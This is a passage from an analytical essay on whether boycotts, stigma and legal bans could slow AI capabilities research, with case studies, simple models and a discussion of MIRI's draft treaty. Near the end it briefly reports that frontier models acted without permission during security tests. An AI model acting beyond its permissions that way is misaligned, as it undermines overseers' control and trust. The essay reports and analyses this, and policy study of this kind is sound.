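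Neither argument addresses Elmore's worry that powerful AI may kill everyone, and the prospect of dividends won't reassure someone who believes that. Besiroglu was addressing a wider public, and perhaps future investors and employees, who cared more about the economic promise. Mechanize predicted explosive growth, higher living standards and goods that nobody can yet imagine. These predictions let its staff see their work as beneficial and made it easier for them to disregard people who called them traitors.

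The critics also had little influence over Mechanize's income, which comes from selling simulated workplaces to leading AI companies. In these environments, a model is given a task, such as adding a feature to a program or finding a bug, and software grades the result. The AI company then uses the grade as a reward in training, which strengthens whatever led to good work. This improves models mainly by giving them better practice material, though it also counts as algorithmic progress if it saves compute.

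Mechanize's early investors included Nat Friedman, the former head of GitHub, Patrick Collison, the chief executive of the payments company Stripe, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In April 2026 the company announced that it had raised $9.1 million at a valuation of $500 million, according to Distill Intelligence's *Latest Mechanize News & Updates*, which lists Marco Mascorro, Adam D'Angelo and Devendra Chaplot as backers. That sum buys less than 2 percent of the company. Investors who thought the founders' bad reputation was a serious business risk would probably have insisted on a larger share.

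In August 2026 Google was discussing a deal worth about $1.5 billion to license Mechanize's technology and hire some of its staff. Business Insider first reported the talks, and SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize’s technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026) recounts them. Google wanted to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI in AI coding. Mechanize had 35 people, according to The Next Web's *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup*, so the proposed price was about $43 million per employee, although it would also have paid for the technology.

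Google had completed a deal by 12 September, according to Sina's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026). The final price may differ from the figure discussed in the talks. Besiroglu joined Google DeepMind in August, and more than ten Mechanize engineers reportedly moved there too. Mechanize has a new chief executive and expects to continue its remaining business without its founding team.

Public condemnation didn't prevent any of this. It may have put off some recruits, since the company had only about 35 people after more than a year despite its large ambitions, but start-ups stay small for many reasons. Sixteen months after critics called Besiroglu a traitor, he was working for a frontier company that had far more chips than his start-up and urgently needed his knowledge.

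### The mathematicians' campaign

Mathematicians had reasons of their own to oppose the same companies. In September 2026 some of them announced a new organisation on Proofs and Prompts, a blog about AI and mathematics. The Association for Human Mathematics (2026) is free to join and has working groups on teaching, hiring and journal policies. Its members are asked to make these commitments in public:

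- They will not work for AI companies (required).
- They will not publish texts generated by AI models (required).
- They will abstain from using AI in core mathematical activities (optional).

The Association for Human Mathematics aims first to protect mathematics. On its website, it argues that mathematicians make progress by writing and thinking carefully, and that students lose the chance to learn this if a machine does it for them. It says AI companies use mathematics to advertise their products whatever the consequences for the subject, and that journals face an explosion of submissions written partly by AI. It also objects to the industry's effects on society, the economy and the environment, and to "the threat of unfettered AI growth". Members may fear AI as much as Miller does, but someone could join without believing that AI will kill anyone.

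The ban on working for AI companies is the commitment most likely to affect algorithmic progress, because mathematicians can help design training methods. Suppose mathematicians make up a tenth of the people AI companies want to recruit, and a fifth of those mathematicians sign. The companies would lose 2 percent of their potential recruits before looking for replacements. The other two commitments limit how members use AI. The companies could lose some customers and prestige as a result, but these commitments wouldn't stop anybody from improving a model.

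The association publishes a list of members, which makes the promise harder to break than a private one, because a mathematician who signed and then took a job at OpenAI would have to explain it to colleagues. Signing is a much bigger sacrifice for some people than for others. A professor with a permanent post may never have wanted such a job, but a new PhD who can't find academic work may be turning down the best salary she will ever be offered. The people who would lose the most by signing are probably the ones the companies would most like to hire.

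On 6 October OpenAI released more than 700 files of AI-generated mathematics, including what it presented as solutions to well-known problems. The following day the Association for Human Mathematics urged mathematicians to stop working with the company. In its *Statements* (2026), the association called the release "a demonstration of power" and said that mathematicians had not asked for the work. It also accused OpenAI of ignoring an advisory group on mathematics and AI from which the company had claimed legitimacy. The advisers had opened their first statement by saying that frontier companies should not test advanced mathematical problems on internal models.

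The advisers and the association had both made fairly clear requests. To follow the advice, OpenAI would have had to give up one of its most impressive ways of showing what its models can do. Individual mathematicians who heeded the association's call would have lost fees, access to advanced models or a part in important results, and the association had nothing comparable to offer them.

OpenAI withdrew as a sponsor in a dispute over a letter at Caltech, a visible response to mathematicians' objections. But a lost sponsorship mostly hurts the intended recipient, and OpenAI kept its researchers, chips and interest in mathematics.

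AI systems kept producing proofs. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI, and it was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its mathematics library, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

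The Association for Human Mathematics replied on the day of the announcement. In its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), it argued that no human could claim to understand the proof or take responsibility for it, and that no mathematician could be fully certain it was correct. The Lean check largely removes the doubt about correctness. The objection about understanding is stronger, because mathematicians valued the Riemann hypothesis partly for the ideas they developed while trying to prove it, and a proof that nobody can read may add few new ones.

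The same statement discusses danger more than the association's launch notice did. It warns that scientific power leads to other kinds of power that can threaten human lives, calls for democratic oversight of AI companies, and accuses them of using such milestones as publicity for the superintelligence they want to build. The association's concerns about AI in general may therefore be growing as the systems improve, but its remedy is still for mathematicians to do research without depending on AI companies.

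The Riemann proof also exposed two gaps in the boycott. The October call named only OpenAI, and this proof came from its rival. The association's membership pledge covers every AI company, but it can't bind someone who already works for one and hasn't joined the association, and one such person was enough to produce the proof with an AI as capable as Claude. A Lean proof also needs fewer human referees, so a company that once would have needed respected mathematicians to vouch for its results can now rely partly on a computer to check them.

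Mathematicians also disagree among themselves. Three days before the association's launch, Proofs and Prompts published advice on welcoming AI into the supervision of students' research, and the next day it published a "somewhat optimistic" view of AI in mathematics. A boycott of AI companies works only if most of the people the companies want to hire or consult join it, and some mathematicians would evidently rather work with the technology.

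### Why only KAIST gave its critics what they asked for

| Target | What critics demanded | How far the target depended on them | What compliance would cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| KAIST | A public assurance from the president | Considerably, for visitors, joint research and reputation | A promise, with the Hanwha contract left in place |
| Kilcher | Nothing specific | Very little | Perhaps an apology |
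| Mechanize | Nothing they had agreed on; some wanted the founders not to do it at all | Very little; AI companies were its customers | The whole business |
| OpenAI and other AI companies | An end to tests of advanced problems on internal models; mathematicians were to stop working with OpenAI | Somewhat, for expertise and prestige, but less as AI improves | An important way to develop and display their models |

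A target has a reason to comply if compliance costs less than it expects to lose otherwise. With C for the cost of complying, L for the loss if the critics carry out their threat, and q for the chance that they do, the condition is:

C < q × L

For KAIST, C was close to zero, because its president only had to promise not to do something that he said the university had never planned. Even a small chance of losing foreign partners made the promise worthwhile. A Mechanize founder who owned a tenth of the company when investors valued it at $500 million would have lost $50 million on paper by giving up his stake. Even if his critics were otherwise certain to shun him for life (q = 1), giving it up would have been worthwhile only if their goodwill was worth more than $50 million to him.

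The comparison doesn't show which of the three features mattered most, because KAIST had them all: its critics were clear, it needed them, and they asked for little. There is some evidence that asking for little was essential. During the boycott, KAIST said it would continue to work with Hanwha, so it would probably have refused a demand to end the contract. The signatories might then have had to keep up the boycott for years, and some would no doubt have given up.

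KAIST's critics also told it how to end their boycott, and they ended it once the university complied. Besiroglu had no comparable way to end the criticism except to abandon his company, and Kilcher had none because he couldn't undo what he had done. This fits Braithwaite's view that people respond better to disapproval that has an agreed end. It also fits the economic games that Masclet and colleagues ran, in which disapproval had little effect among strangers. Most of the people who denounced Mechanize online were presumably strangers to its founders, whereas KAIST's researchers expected to meet the signatories at conferences for the rest of their careers.

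None of the four campaigns was an attempt to slow algorithmic progress. The KAIST signatories opposed a use of AI, the critics of GPT-4chan opposed a deceptive experiment, and the mathematicians mainly want to protect their own subject. The critics of Mechanize came closest, because they objected to work that makes frontier models more capable, and they achieved the least. This is weak evidence, because it is a single case and those critics never organised a boycott. They argued on social media with founders who had already decided to leave.

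A better-organised campaign would still have to find people whom the frontier companies can't do without. Academics had influence over KAIST because it needed them as partners. Google and OpenAI depend much more on their own staff, whose resignations and protests would threaten them more than an outsider's refusal to visit. To copy the KAIST approach, those employees would also have to agree on a specific demand that a company could meet.

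## What happens to research pushed outside legal and collaborative channels?

If employees persuaded a frontier company to drop a line of research, somebody else could take it up and might be less careful. People have long made this objection to plans for stopping dangerous technologies. A well-known version comes from a 2000 dispute between the American computing pioneers Bill Joy and Ray Kurzweil.

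### Joy's proposal and Kurzweil's reply

Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, warned about genetic engineering, nanotechnology (building things atom by atom) and robotics in "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" (*Wired*, April 2000). Nuclear weapons require rare materials and large factories, but he feared small groups would soon be able to make things that copy themselves, such as engineered germs. He wanted scientists to give up the most dangerous research, a policy he called relinquishment.

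In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) argued that abandoning a broad field would push it underground, where work would continue without ethics or regulation and terrorists and other irresponsible people "would have a monopoly on deadly expertise". This was his main objection to giving up whole fields, though he agreed that the dangers were real and wrote that he had helped bring them to Joy's attention. He also argued that cancer patients would lose future treatments and that a country that held back would commit "economic suicide". He added that nobody could shut down nanotechnology at its source, because many industries were making their parts smaller for their own reasons.

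Ralph Merkle, a nanotechnology researcher, said in an interview excerpted in the Foresight Institute's *Merkle to ACM* that relinquishment "unless it is absolutely 100 percent effective, is not effective at all". If 99.99 percent of people complied, he said, the other 0.01 percent would develop the technology. *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, by a founder of the magazine *Extropy*, dismissed worldwide relinquishment as unrealistic.

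Kurzweil did support what he called "fine-grained" relinquishment. For example, he endorsed a proposed guideline against building machines that can copy themselves in a natural environment, but not against the rest of nanotechnology. A norm against making AI training more efficient would be very broad by that standard, because even engineers who only want to lower an electricity bill contribute to algorithmic progress.

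### How many people would carry on?

On the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that some people would defy a ban on publishing new algorithms, since nobody can stop scientists from thinking about them in private. But they expect the ban to deter nearly all companies and perhaps 99.9 percent of people. They argue that police and intelligence agencies could deal with the rest, who would also have much less money.

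They offer no data for that figure, and Scher (2026) is less optimistic. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, he guesses that criminal penalties, together with the stigma they would probably bring, would reduce total research effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, which is 10 to 100 times what a 99.9 percent reduction would leave. He calls the estimate speculative and says it depends on how seriously governments enforce the law. Scher works at Soares's institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), so he has no obvious reason to understate what a ban could do.

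Social pressure alone would presumably deter far fewer people than a law would. In Kempner's survey of scientists whom politicians had attacked, 17 percent dropped a study or chose not to renew one.

Merkle's 99.99 percent is close to Yudkowsky and Soares's 99.9 percent, but they reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about what the remaining people could achieve. Merkle assumes that those people would succeed and doesn't ask how long it would take. That assumption may be reasonable for a weapon that a few competent people can make, but thousands of researchers have contributed to today's AI.

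One participant in an online discussion argued that driving AI research underground would be a very good result. On this view, the danger comes mainly from thousands of researchers who are free to talk to each other. Each discovery depends on the one before, so a small group that can't publish its results or read anyone else's has to make every discovery itself. The same person thought governments were very unlikely to drive the research underground.

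### Ten thousand researchers or ten

Suppose AI needs five more discoveries before it becomes dangerous, and 10,000 researchers who share their results would make all five in one year. At the same rate per person, 100 researchers who still share their results would need 100 years, and an isolated group of ten would need 1,000 years.

| Who carries on | Time if output is proportional to people | Time if much of the work is duplicated (p = 0.5) | Proportional output, with AI multiplying it by 100 |
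|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 who share | 1 year | 1 year | 4 days |
| 1,000 who share | 10 years | 3 years | 5 weeks |
| 100 who share | 100 years | 10 years | 1 year |
| One isolated group of 10 | 1,000 years | 32 years | 10 years |

The second and third rows match the two ends of Scher's guess, and the last matches a ban that deters 99.9 percent. The third column uses p = 0.5 from the simple model of algorithmic progress, so losing most of the community slows progress less. An isolated group would then need 32 years, which is still long, but short enough that its younger members could expect to finish the work.

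Secrecy itself also delays research. Suppose 100 people continue working in ten groups of ten that share nothing, so each group has to make all five discoveries itself. If discoveries come at random, at the same average rate per person, the first group to finish would take about 440 years on average, compared with 100 years if the groups pooled their results.

These figures depend on several assumptions that may be wrong:

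- Everyone is equally productive. If the ten who carry on include some of the best researchers in the world, they will need less time.
- All five discoveries still have to be made by AI researchers. In reality a useful idea might come from lawful work in another field.
- The people who carry on have enough chips. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the innovations in two leading models took only modest computing power to develop. But an underground group could run few of the large experiments that other ideas need.

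The biggest uncertainty is how much AI agents will speed up research. If they multiply each person's output a hundredfold, 100 researchers would again need only one year. The ban would still slow them by the same factor, since an open community with the same agents would need only four days, but a year gives safety research very little time to catch up. A hundredfold gain is far more than the fourfold gain Anthropic's engineers have reported, and the agents would need chips that a good ban would keep from the researchers. Even so, every improvement in AI's ability to do research before a ban makes the ban less useful.

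Kurzweil was probably right that the people who kept doing the research would be less responsible on average, though he underrated how much isolation would slow them. Suppose an open community has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe when it makes the last discovery, and an underground one has a 50 percent chance. If the underground group needs a century, the ban looks worthwhile, because it gives safety researchers time to prepare and police time to find the group. If AI has cut the century to a year, the harm from extra carelessness may outweigh the benefit of the delay.

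### Why good intentions don't help

Well-meaning people can also do harm by ignoring a ban. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group of people who care only about the common good and who each have the power to do something that affects everyone else. If each acts on their own judgement, someone will go ahead more often than is best, because only one person has to overestimate the benefits. This is the unilateralist's curse.

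Suppose that publishing a new training method would do more harm than good, and that each researcher who knows the method has a 5 percent chance of misjudging this and publishing it. If only one person knows it, the chance of publication is 5 percent. If ten people know it and judge independently, the chance is 40 percent (1 − 0.95¹⁰). With 100 people it is over 99 percent.

A ban reduces the number of people who might publish dangerous work because they misjudge the danger. But those who think the work is harmless have the most reason to continue, so they are more likely to remain. If only ten researchers remain and each independently has a 50 percent chance of misjudging the danger, at least one will almost certainly publish (1 − 0.5¹⁰ = 99.9 percent). This is a serious problem for sanctions, because publication also ends the isolation that makes small groups slow.

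Bostrom and his colleagues recommend a principle of conformity, under which people who could act alone give weight to what the rest of the group thinks. A reply, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, quotes their admission that the principle might not have done well in the past, since much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whom their contemporaries opposed. The earlier version of their paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), gave Galileo as an example of someone who might have had to stop under the principle. The reply also argues that fear, loyalty and the loss of funding already discourage most people from acting alone, so more pressure to conform would hold back progress in general.

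One commenter on that reply thought the curse could be harmless for most of history and then suddenly become harmful. Other astronomers could have corrected Galileo if he had been wrong, but a mistake about superintelligence might be impossible to correct. Another commenter suggested that people should "think unilaterally, act multilaterally", which would protect those who argue that AI is safe while asking them not to act on that view by themselves.

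The argument also assumes that everyone wants the common good, but some researchers want money or fame and would publish even if they knew the harm. And it assumes that people don't learn from each other's restraint, as a discussion of *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* points out. A sensible researcher who finds that 99 colleagues had the same method and kept it to themselves would wonder why. But if sanctions keep them silent, through fear of prison or shunning, she can learn little from their silence about whether they think the method is dangerous, and she may decide that most of them secretly agree with her.

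### When world science split in two

During the First World War, hostility between countries cut many scientists off from the colleagues they had learned most from. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) uses this split to measure how isolation affects research.

In October 1914, 93 German intellectuals signed a manifesto supporting their country's conduct in the war, which included the killing of Belgian civilians. Fourteen of them were Nobel laureates in science. After the war, Allied scientists punished their German and Austrian colleagues with a boycott. They set up an International Research Council that kept scientists from the Central Powers out of associations and meetings. Conference organisers barred Germans from every international conference in 1919 and still barred them from about half in 1925. The boycott formally ended in June 1926.

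Journals stopped arriving on time during World War I. Stamps in Harvard's library show that a German chemistry journal took about 26 days to arrive before the war, about 500 days in 1917, and about 100 days in the early 1920s. Scientists' citations of recent research from the other side fell by about 85 percent relative to their citations of work from their own country. Their citations of foreign papers from before the war didn't fall in the same way, so they were probably unaware of the newer work rather than refusing to cite it out of spite.

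To find out whether this harmed their own research, Iaria and his colleagues compared scientists who had relied on different countries for their best ideas. They followed 8,734 university scientists in many countries from 1905 to 1930, and defined leading work as the 1 percent of papers that later researchers cited most. American biochemists, for example, had drawn heavily on leading work from the Central Powers, while American biologists had relied mostly on leading work from the United States. Both groups lived through the same war in the same country, but the biochemists lost access to much more of what they had been reading.

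After 1914, American biochemists published about 30 percent fewer papers a year in top journals than the comparison with biologists would predict. The effect on outstanding work was even greater. Before the split, scientists in a field like American biochemistry had about a 0.1 percent chance each year of publishing a paper worthy of a Nobel nomination, and the split reduced that chance to effectively zero.

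Losing access also harmed technology. Iaria and his colleagues identified words that scientists had introduced in the titles of their papers, such as "magnetron", and searched more than 2.5 million American patents for them. Scientists who had lost access to leading foreign work introduced fewer new terms, and fewer that later appeared in patents. The more productive half of scientists lost 5 to 15 times as much output as the less productive half in absolute numbers, but less in proportion to what they had published before.

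The study can't separate the effects of the boycott from those of the war that came before it. Still, damage from the fighting is unlikely to explain the American results, because nobody fought on American soil. The wider results also hold when chemists, many of whom had worked on poison gas, are excluded. In the American research fields that had relied most on the other side's work, output didn't recover until 1930. These Americans were on the side that imposed the boycott, so it harmed the boycotters' own research too.

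This is the best evidence that cutting researchers off from each other slows them down. The biochemists kept their laboratories, salaries and American colleagues, and still lost almost a third of their output. A secret group of ten would have none of those advantages. In LMU's *Science is always best when international collaboration is involved* (2022), Fabian Waldinger, an economist who co-wrote the study, warned that a boycott of Russian scientists could slow scientific progress, which is the effect that people who want to slow AI research are hoping for in their own case.

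A boycott today would isolate AI researchers much less, as long as everyone else kept publishing. A German chemist in 1920 couldn't attend the meetings, and Americans got his journals months late, but an AI researcher whom every university shuns can read a new paper online within minutes of its release. Shunned researchers would still lose some personal contact, which matters. In their summary on the economics website VoxEU, Iaria and his colleagues argue that newcomers need guidance from leading scientists to recognise which of the millions of published papers are at the frontier. Someone at a frontier company, though, can get that guidance from coworkers.

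### A secret programme under a treaty

The Soviet Union avoided much of the weakness of small groups by running a very large biological weapons programme in secret. The United States gave up its offensive biological weapons in 1969, and in 1972 both countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons. The Soviet government then expanded its programme. Much of the new work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that officially developed medicines and vaccines, and the programme as a whole eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Soviet biology had fallen behind the West, and the biologist Yuri Ovchinnikov had helped to persuade the country's leaders that military money could modernise it. The programme's scientists received more funding after the ban than before it.

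Secrecy made accidents worse. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat, and foreign scientists could not properly investigate until the Soviet Union collapsed. In 1988 Nikolai Ustinov, a researcher at a Siberian institute, died after accidentally pricking himself while working with the Marburg virus, and officials kept that secret too. Laboratories elsewhere could have learned from both accidents if they had heard about them.

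*Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), by the political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, argues that secrecy also slowed the Soviet bioweapons programme, because dividing the work among closed institutes stopped scientists from learning from each other. The programme still lasted almost two decades because a superpower was willing to keep funding it despite the lost progress. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.

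Foreign disapproval could hardly affect people whose real jobs were secret, because colleagues can only shun someone if they know what she does. Governments would have even stronger reasons to cheat on a ban on AI research, because better AI brings commercial as well as military advantages. But cheating might be easier to detect, since an AI ban could provide for inspectors, which the 1972 treaty lacked, and training a frontier model requires large data centres.

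### A disreputable subject finds private money

Research on artificial general intelligence (AGI) was also pushed to the margins, though less severely. In the early 2000s most academics in AI worked on specific problems such as speech recognition, and the disappointments of earlier decades had made them wary of anyone who promised a machine that could think like a person. Shane Legg, a computer scientist who helped to popularise the term AGI, later recalled that talking about it then put people on the "lunatic fringe". Those who persisted had their own small conferences and a few sympathetic laboratories. They could also go to the Singularity Summit, an annual meeting that Kurzweil, the investor Peter Thiel and MIRI (then called the Singularity Institute) started in 2006.

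In 2010 Legg founded DeepMind in London with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. They approached Thiel at that year's summit, and he became an early investor, as did Elon Musk and Jaan Tallinn, who had helped create Skype. Google bought the company in 2014 for a reported £400 million. Research on a subject that many academics had considered embarrassing now had the backing of one of the world's richest companies, with some of the largest data centres. Embryo-editing companies have likewise turned to private investors to fund work that most scientists in their field won't do.

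Academics' scorn for AGI probably wasn't the main reason researchers joined DeepMind. The company could pay better salaries than a university and buy more computers, so it might have attracted the same people even if AGI had been respectable. Universities also had little AGI research to drive out. But scorn had left the subject to people who didn't much mind what their colleagues thought, and who were ready when private money became available.

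Those people weren't necessarily careless. Legg said in 2011 that AI was the risk this century that worried him most. This is some evidence against Kurzweil's assumption that the least responsible people take up the work that respectable people avoid. But it also shows that worried people can speed up the technology they fear.

Academics disapproved of AGI as a goal but had little objection to the methods used to pursue it. Researchers could improve neural networks, or study how machines learn from rewards, without mentioning general intelligence. In 2013, DeepMind combined these methods to train a program that played Atari games. Disapproval of the goal alone was therefore unlikely to slow algorithmic progress much.

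### What outsiders would no longer see

DeepMind was private, but it published many of its results in leading journals, where its rivals could examine them. Research that is disreputable but legal usually stays visible in this way because researchers want credit for it, while illegal research usually stays hidden.

When research isn't published, outside scientists can't check its results or warn that a method is dangerous. They also can't use the method themselves, which is a benefit for people who want to slow algorithmic progress. Those people would know less about how close anyone was to superintelligence, but progress would probably be slower.

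Losing outside review has no such benefit. METR's staff could spend eleven weeks at Anthropic because the company let them in, and no illegal project would do the same. Scher suggests that evaluators could test the models of companies that have declared their work, and treat an unexplained improvement as a reason to investigate. This can't work on a project that is secret from the start, because evaluators would have no model to test.

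Incident reports would disappear too. A legal company that loses control of a system can warn others without admitting to a crime, but an underground group would reveal its existence by doing so. If it stayed silent, other groups might repeat its mistake, and the public would know nothing about the danger until an accident was too big to hide, as happened with the 1979 anthrax leak in Sverdlovsk.

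Frontier companies already keep many of their methods secret. A ban would also take away the partial view that outsiders now get from public products, staff lists and employees who can speak to journalists.

### How MIRI's draft treaty treats research

The draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 tries to stop dangerous research while keeping the researchers in view. It would restrict four kinds of work:

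- better methods of training general-purpose AI, if they greatly increase its abilities or reduce the compute it needs
- methods of training AI outside monitored data centres
- advances in making AI chips
- more powerful or more efficient chip designs

Research on particular uses of AI, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, would remain legal as long as it didn't make AI more capable in general. An international body would divide the restricted work into prohibited research and controlled research, the second of which could continue under supervision. A researcher could ask that body whether her project was allowed. But the body could change the boundary as technology developed, so a lawful project might become unlawful halfway through.

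Each country would create an agency to stay in touch with people in neighbouring fields, punish violations and receive reports of accidental discoveries. A statistician who stumbled on a much cheaper way to train AI could report it to the agency, which would keep it secret. If she faced only social pressure, she would have to either publish the method or keep quiet and hope that nobody else found it.

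Inspectors could interview people who used to do restricted research, track their jobs and work full-time inside the riskiest organisations. Scher and colleagues also want to use incentives, and cite the International Science and Technology Center, established in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear researchers in peaceful jobs so that they wouldn't sell their skills elsewhere. Campaigners who rely on stigma could learn from this. If they drive researchers out of AI without offering them other work, those researchers may accept the first employer who doesn't care about their past.

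The draft relies heavily on insiders to uncover secret projects. Governments would protect whistleblowers from retaliation, offer them and their families asylum, and refuse to enforce any contract that required their silence. In his later paper, Scher rates whistleblowers and intelligence work as probably the most effective ways to find hidden projects. Pasechnik's defection supports this view, though it came about 15 years after the Soviet Union expanded its programme.

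The plan is weakest in its treatment of the most powerful countries. A government would have to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours, but only if the treaty's executive council agreed by consensus. The council's first members would be the United States and China, so each could apparently veto an inspection of itself. Each would also gather its own intelligence, which might reveal that the other was cheating but could not give inspectors access to a site. The draft lets countries respond to credible evidence with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military force.

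Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea and that they take no pleasure in proposing it. Scher adds that governments could abuse such restrictions to suppress legitimate research or persecute political opponents. American courts might also object. Since 1946 the United States has treated information about nuclear weapons design as secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it, but the Supreme Court has never decided whether this violates freedom of speech. It might have done so after the government tried in 1979 to stop a magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case.

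Much of the plan also depends on AI research still needing people. Scher writes that most AI research currently requires both chips and human experts. He expects that AI will eventually be able to do the research without the experts, and he would like governments to prevent the development of such systems. If they fail, a secret project will need only chips. It will have no researchers for inspectors to interview or for colleagues to shun, and far fewer people who might blow the whistle.

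## Could sanctions damage safety work?

Employees of a legal company, unlike those of a secret project, can warn the public about what it is doing. In 2026, more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies asked for ways to slow AI down, and one resigned in front of a very large audience. Sanctions could make such warnings rarer by driving worried people out of the companies or discouraging them from joining.

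### The selection argument

Stigma most affects people who care what others think or already have doubts about their work. In the Swiss labour-market experiment, the students who wouldn't lie for money were also less willing to take the harmful job. If AI researchers are similar, stigma would leave each company with its least worried staff, much as Alexander feared it would leave the field to the least careful companies. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that when an organisation gets worse, the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave, though they would also have complained loudest had they stayed.

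Suppose a company has 1,000 capabilities researchers, of whom 300 are worried about catastrophe. Stigma drives out 40 percent of the worried ones and 10 percent of the rest. The company then fills the vacancies with equally good people who don't mind the stigma. With p = 0.5 in the simple model of algorithmic progress, the figures are:

| Stage | Worried | Not worried | Worried share | Speed of progress |
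|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the stigma | 300 | 700 | 30% | 100% |
| After the departures | 180 | 630 | 22% | 90% |
| After the company has hired replacements | 180 | 820 | 18% | 100% |

The last row is the worst result for the critics, because the company is as fast as before and has fewer people who might object to a reckless decision. Sanctions could also slow safety research more than capabilities research. On the same assumptions, a safety team made up entirely of worried people would lose 40 percent of its members and 23 percent of its speed, while capabilities research would slow by 10 percent. Those who left could continue safety research elsewhere, but usually without access to the company's newest models.

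Supporters of sanctions can reply that a researcher who leaves a company takes her skills with her and makes it harder for the company to present itself as responsible. She can also tell the public what her colleagues say in private. Events at the frontier companies in 2026 give some evidence for both arguments. However, none of the departures is known to have resulted from stigma, so the events are better evidence of the effects of worried people speaking out or leaving than of what would make them leave.

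### What scarce researchers can obtain

The best researchers have a lot of influence because AI companies can't easily replace them. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reports that competition for the most sought-after researchers pushed pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025. An OpenAI investor told her that AI chief executives have to prioritise safety and accept regulation to keep top researchers.

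OpenAI has changed course on several matters that its researchers cared about. Its president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some of them had openly criticised. The company also backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a bill in California on independent audits. Employees told Curi that they had helped move the company from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. A source close to the Trump administration also believed that researchers had influence, complaining that they had "neutered" the company.

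OpenAI's spokesperson instead said that the company bases its policies on what it sees in its own technology and how quickly that technology is advancing. People close to the companies also said that executives were adapting to a political backlash and a series of safety incidents. Researchers were probably one cause among several. The changes they obtained concerned politics and oversight, and neither state bill, as Curi describes them, is about stopping research into better training methods.

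Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic also took steps to pause training while they investigated models that had acted without permission during security tests. She attributes this partly to growing concern about such incidents, including among staff. But OpenAI told reporters on 8 September that it had started training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August, so its pause was either short or limited.

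### The "Pacing the Frontier" petition

On 28 July employees of the leading companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a petition asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It launched with 1,134 signatures, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Nolan (2026) reported more than 1,200 by the following day, including some from senior executives, in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. By September there were more than 1,300.

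The petition asked governments to prepare ways of coordinating in future, which is less than its name suggests. As Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, it did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The signatories addressed the government rather than their employers, and didn't threaten to stop work. This made the petition easy to sign. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and OpenAI's head of research both signed, according to The Standard's *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare leaders warn*. Sam Altman did not, but said in an interview published the same day that developers might need to slow down voluntarily.

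Even so, the petition is evidence that some people who still work at these companies care about the danger. It also gave politicians a reason to take the danger seriously that outside critics couldn't give, because the people who signed it are building the systems they want to be able to slow down.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon went further than the petition and resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, after three years of research at OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. He wrote on X that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He thought OpenAI's staff hadn't fully absorbed the stakes, while Anthropic's staff had but felt they had to get there first because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. He suggested that a solution might require a temporary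 ban on improving models' capabilities, and he urged other researchers to "call for different conditions", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026).

Coxon left Anthropic two months before his shares would have vested, which gave him an answer to critics who say that AI companies talk about extinction to make their products sound powerful. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he no longer had anything to gain from raising the company's valuation.

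Several people still at Anthropic supported him. Evan Hubinger, who leads its research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

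Marks's remark is only one manager's impression, but it matters for the selection argument. If the most senior people are the most worried, a stigma that worked mainly on worried people would also remove some of the most skilled. Losing them would slow progress more than losing average researchers, but it would also remove the people with the most authority to stop a dangerous project. Worry alone, however, has not stopped these senior people from building the technology. Marks said companies continue because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

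Coxon's warning reached the public. paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, counted 169 million views of his first post by 13 September. Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024, over similar concerns, drew about 6 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million. paddo attributes the difference to the colleagues who confirmed what Coxon said, because people inside the companies had stayed silent after earlier resignations.

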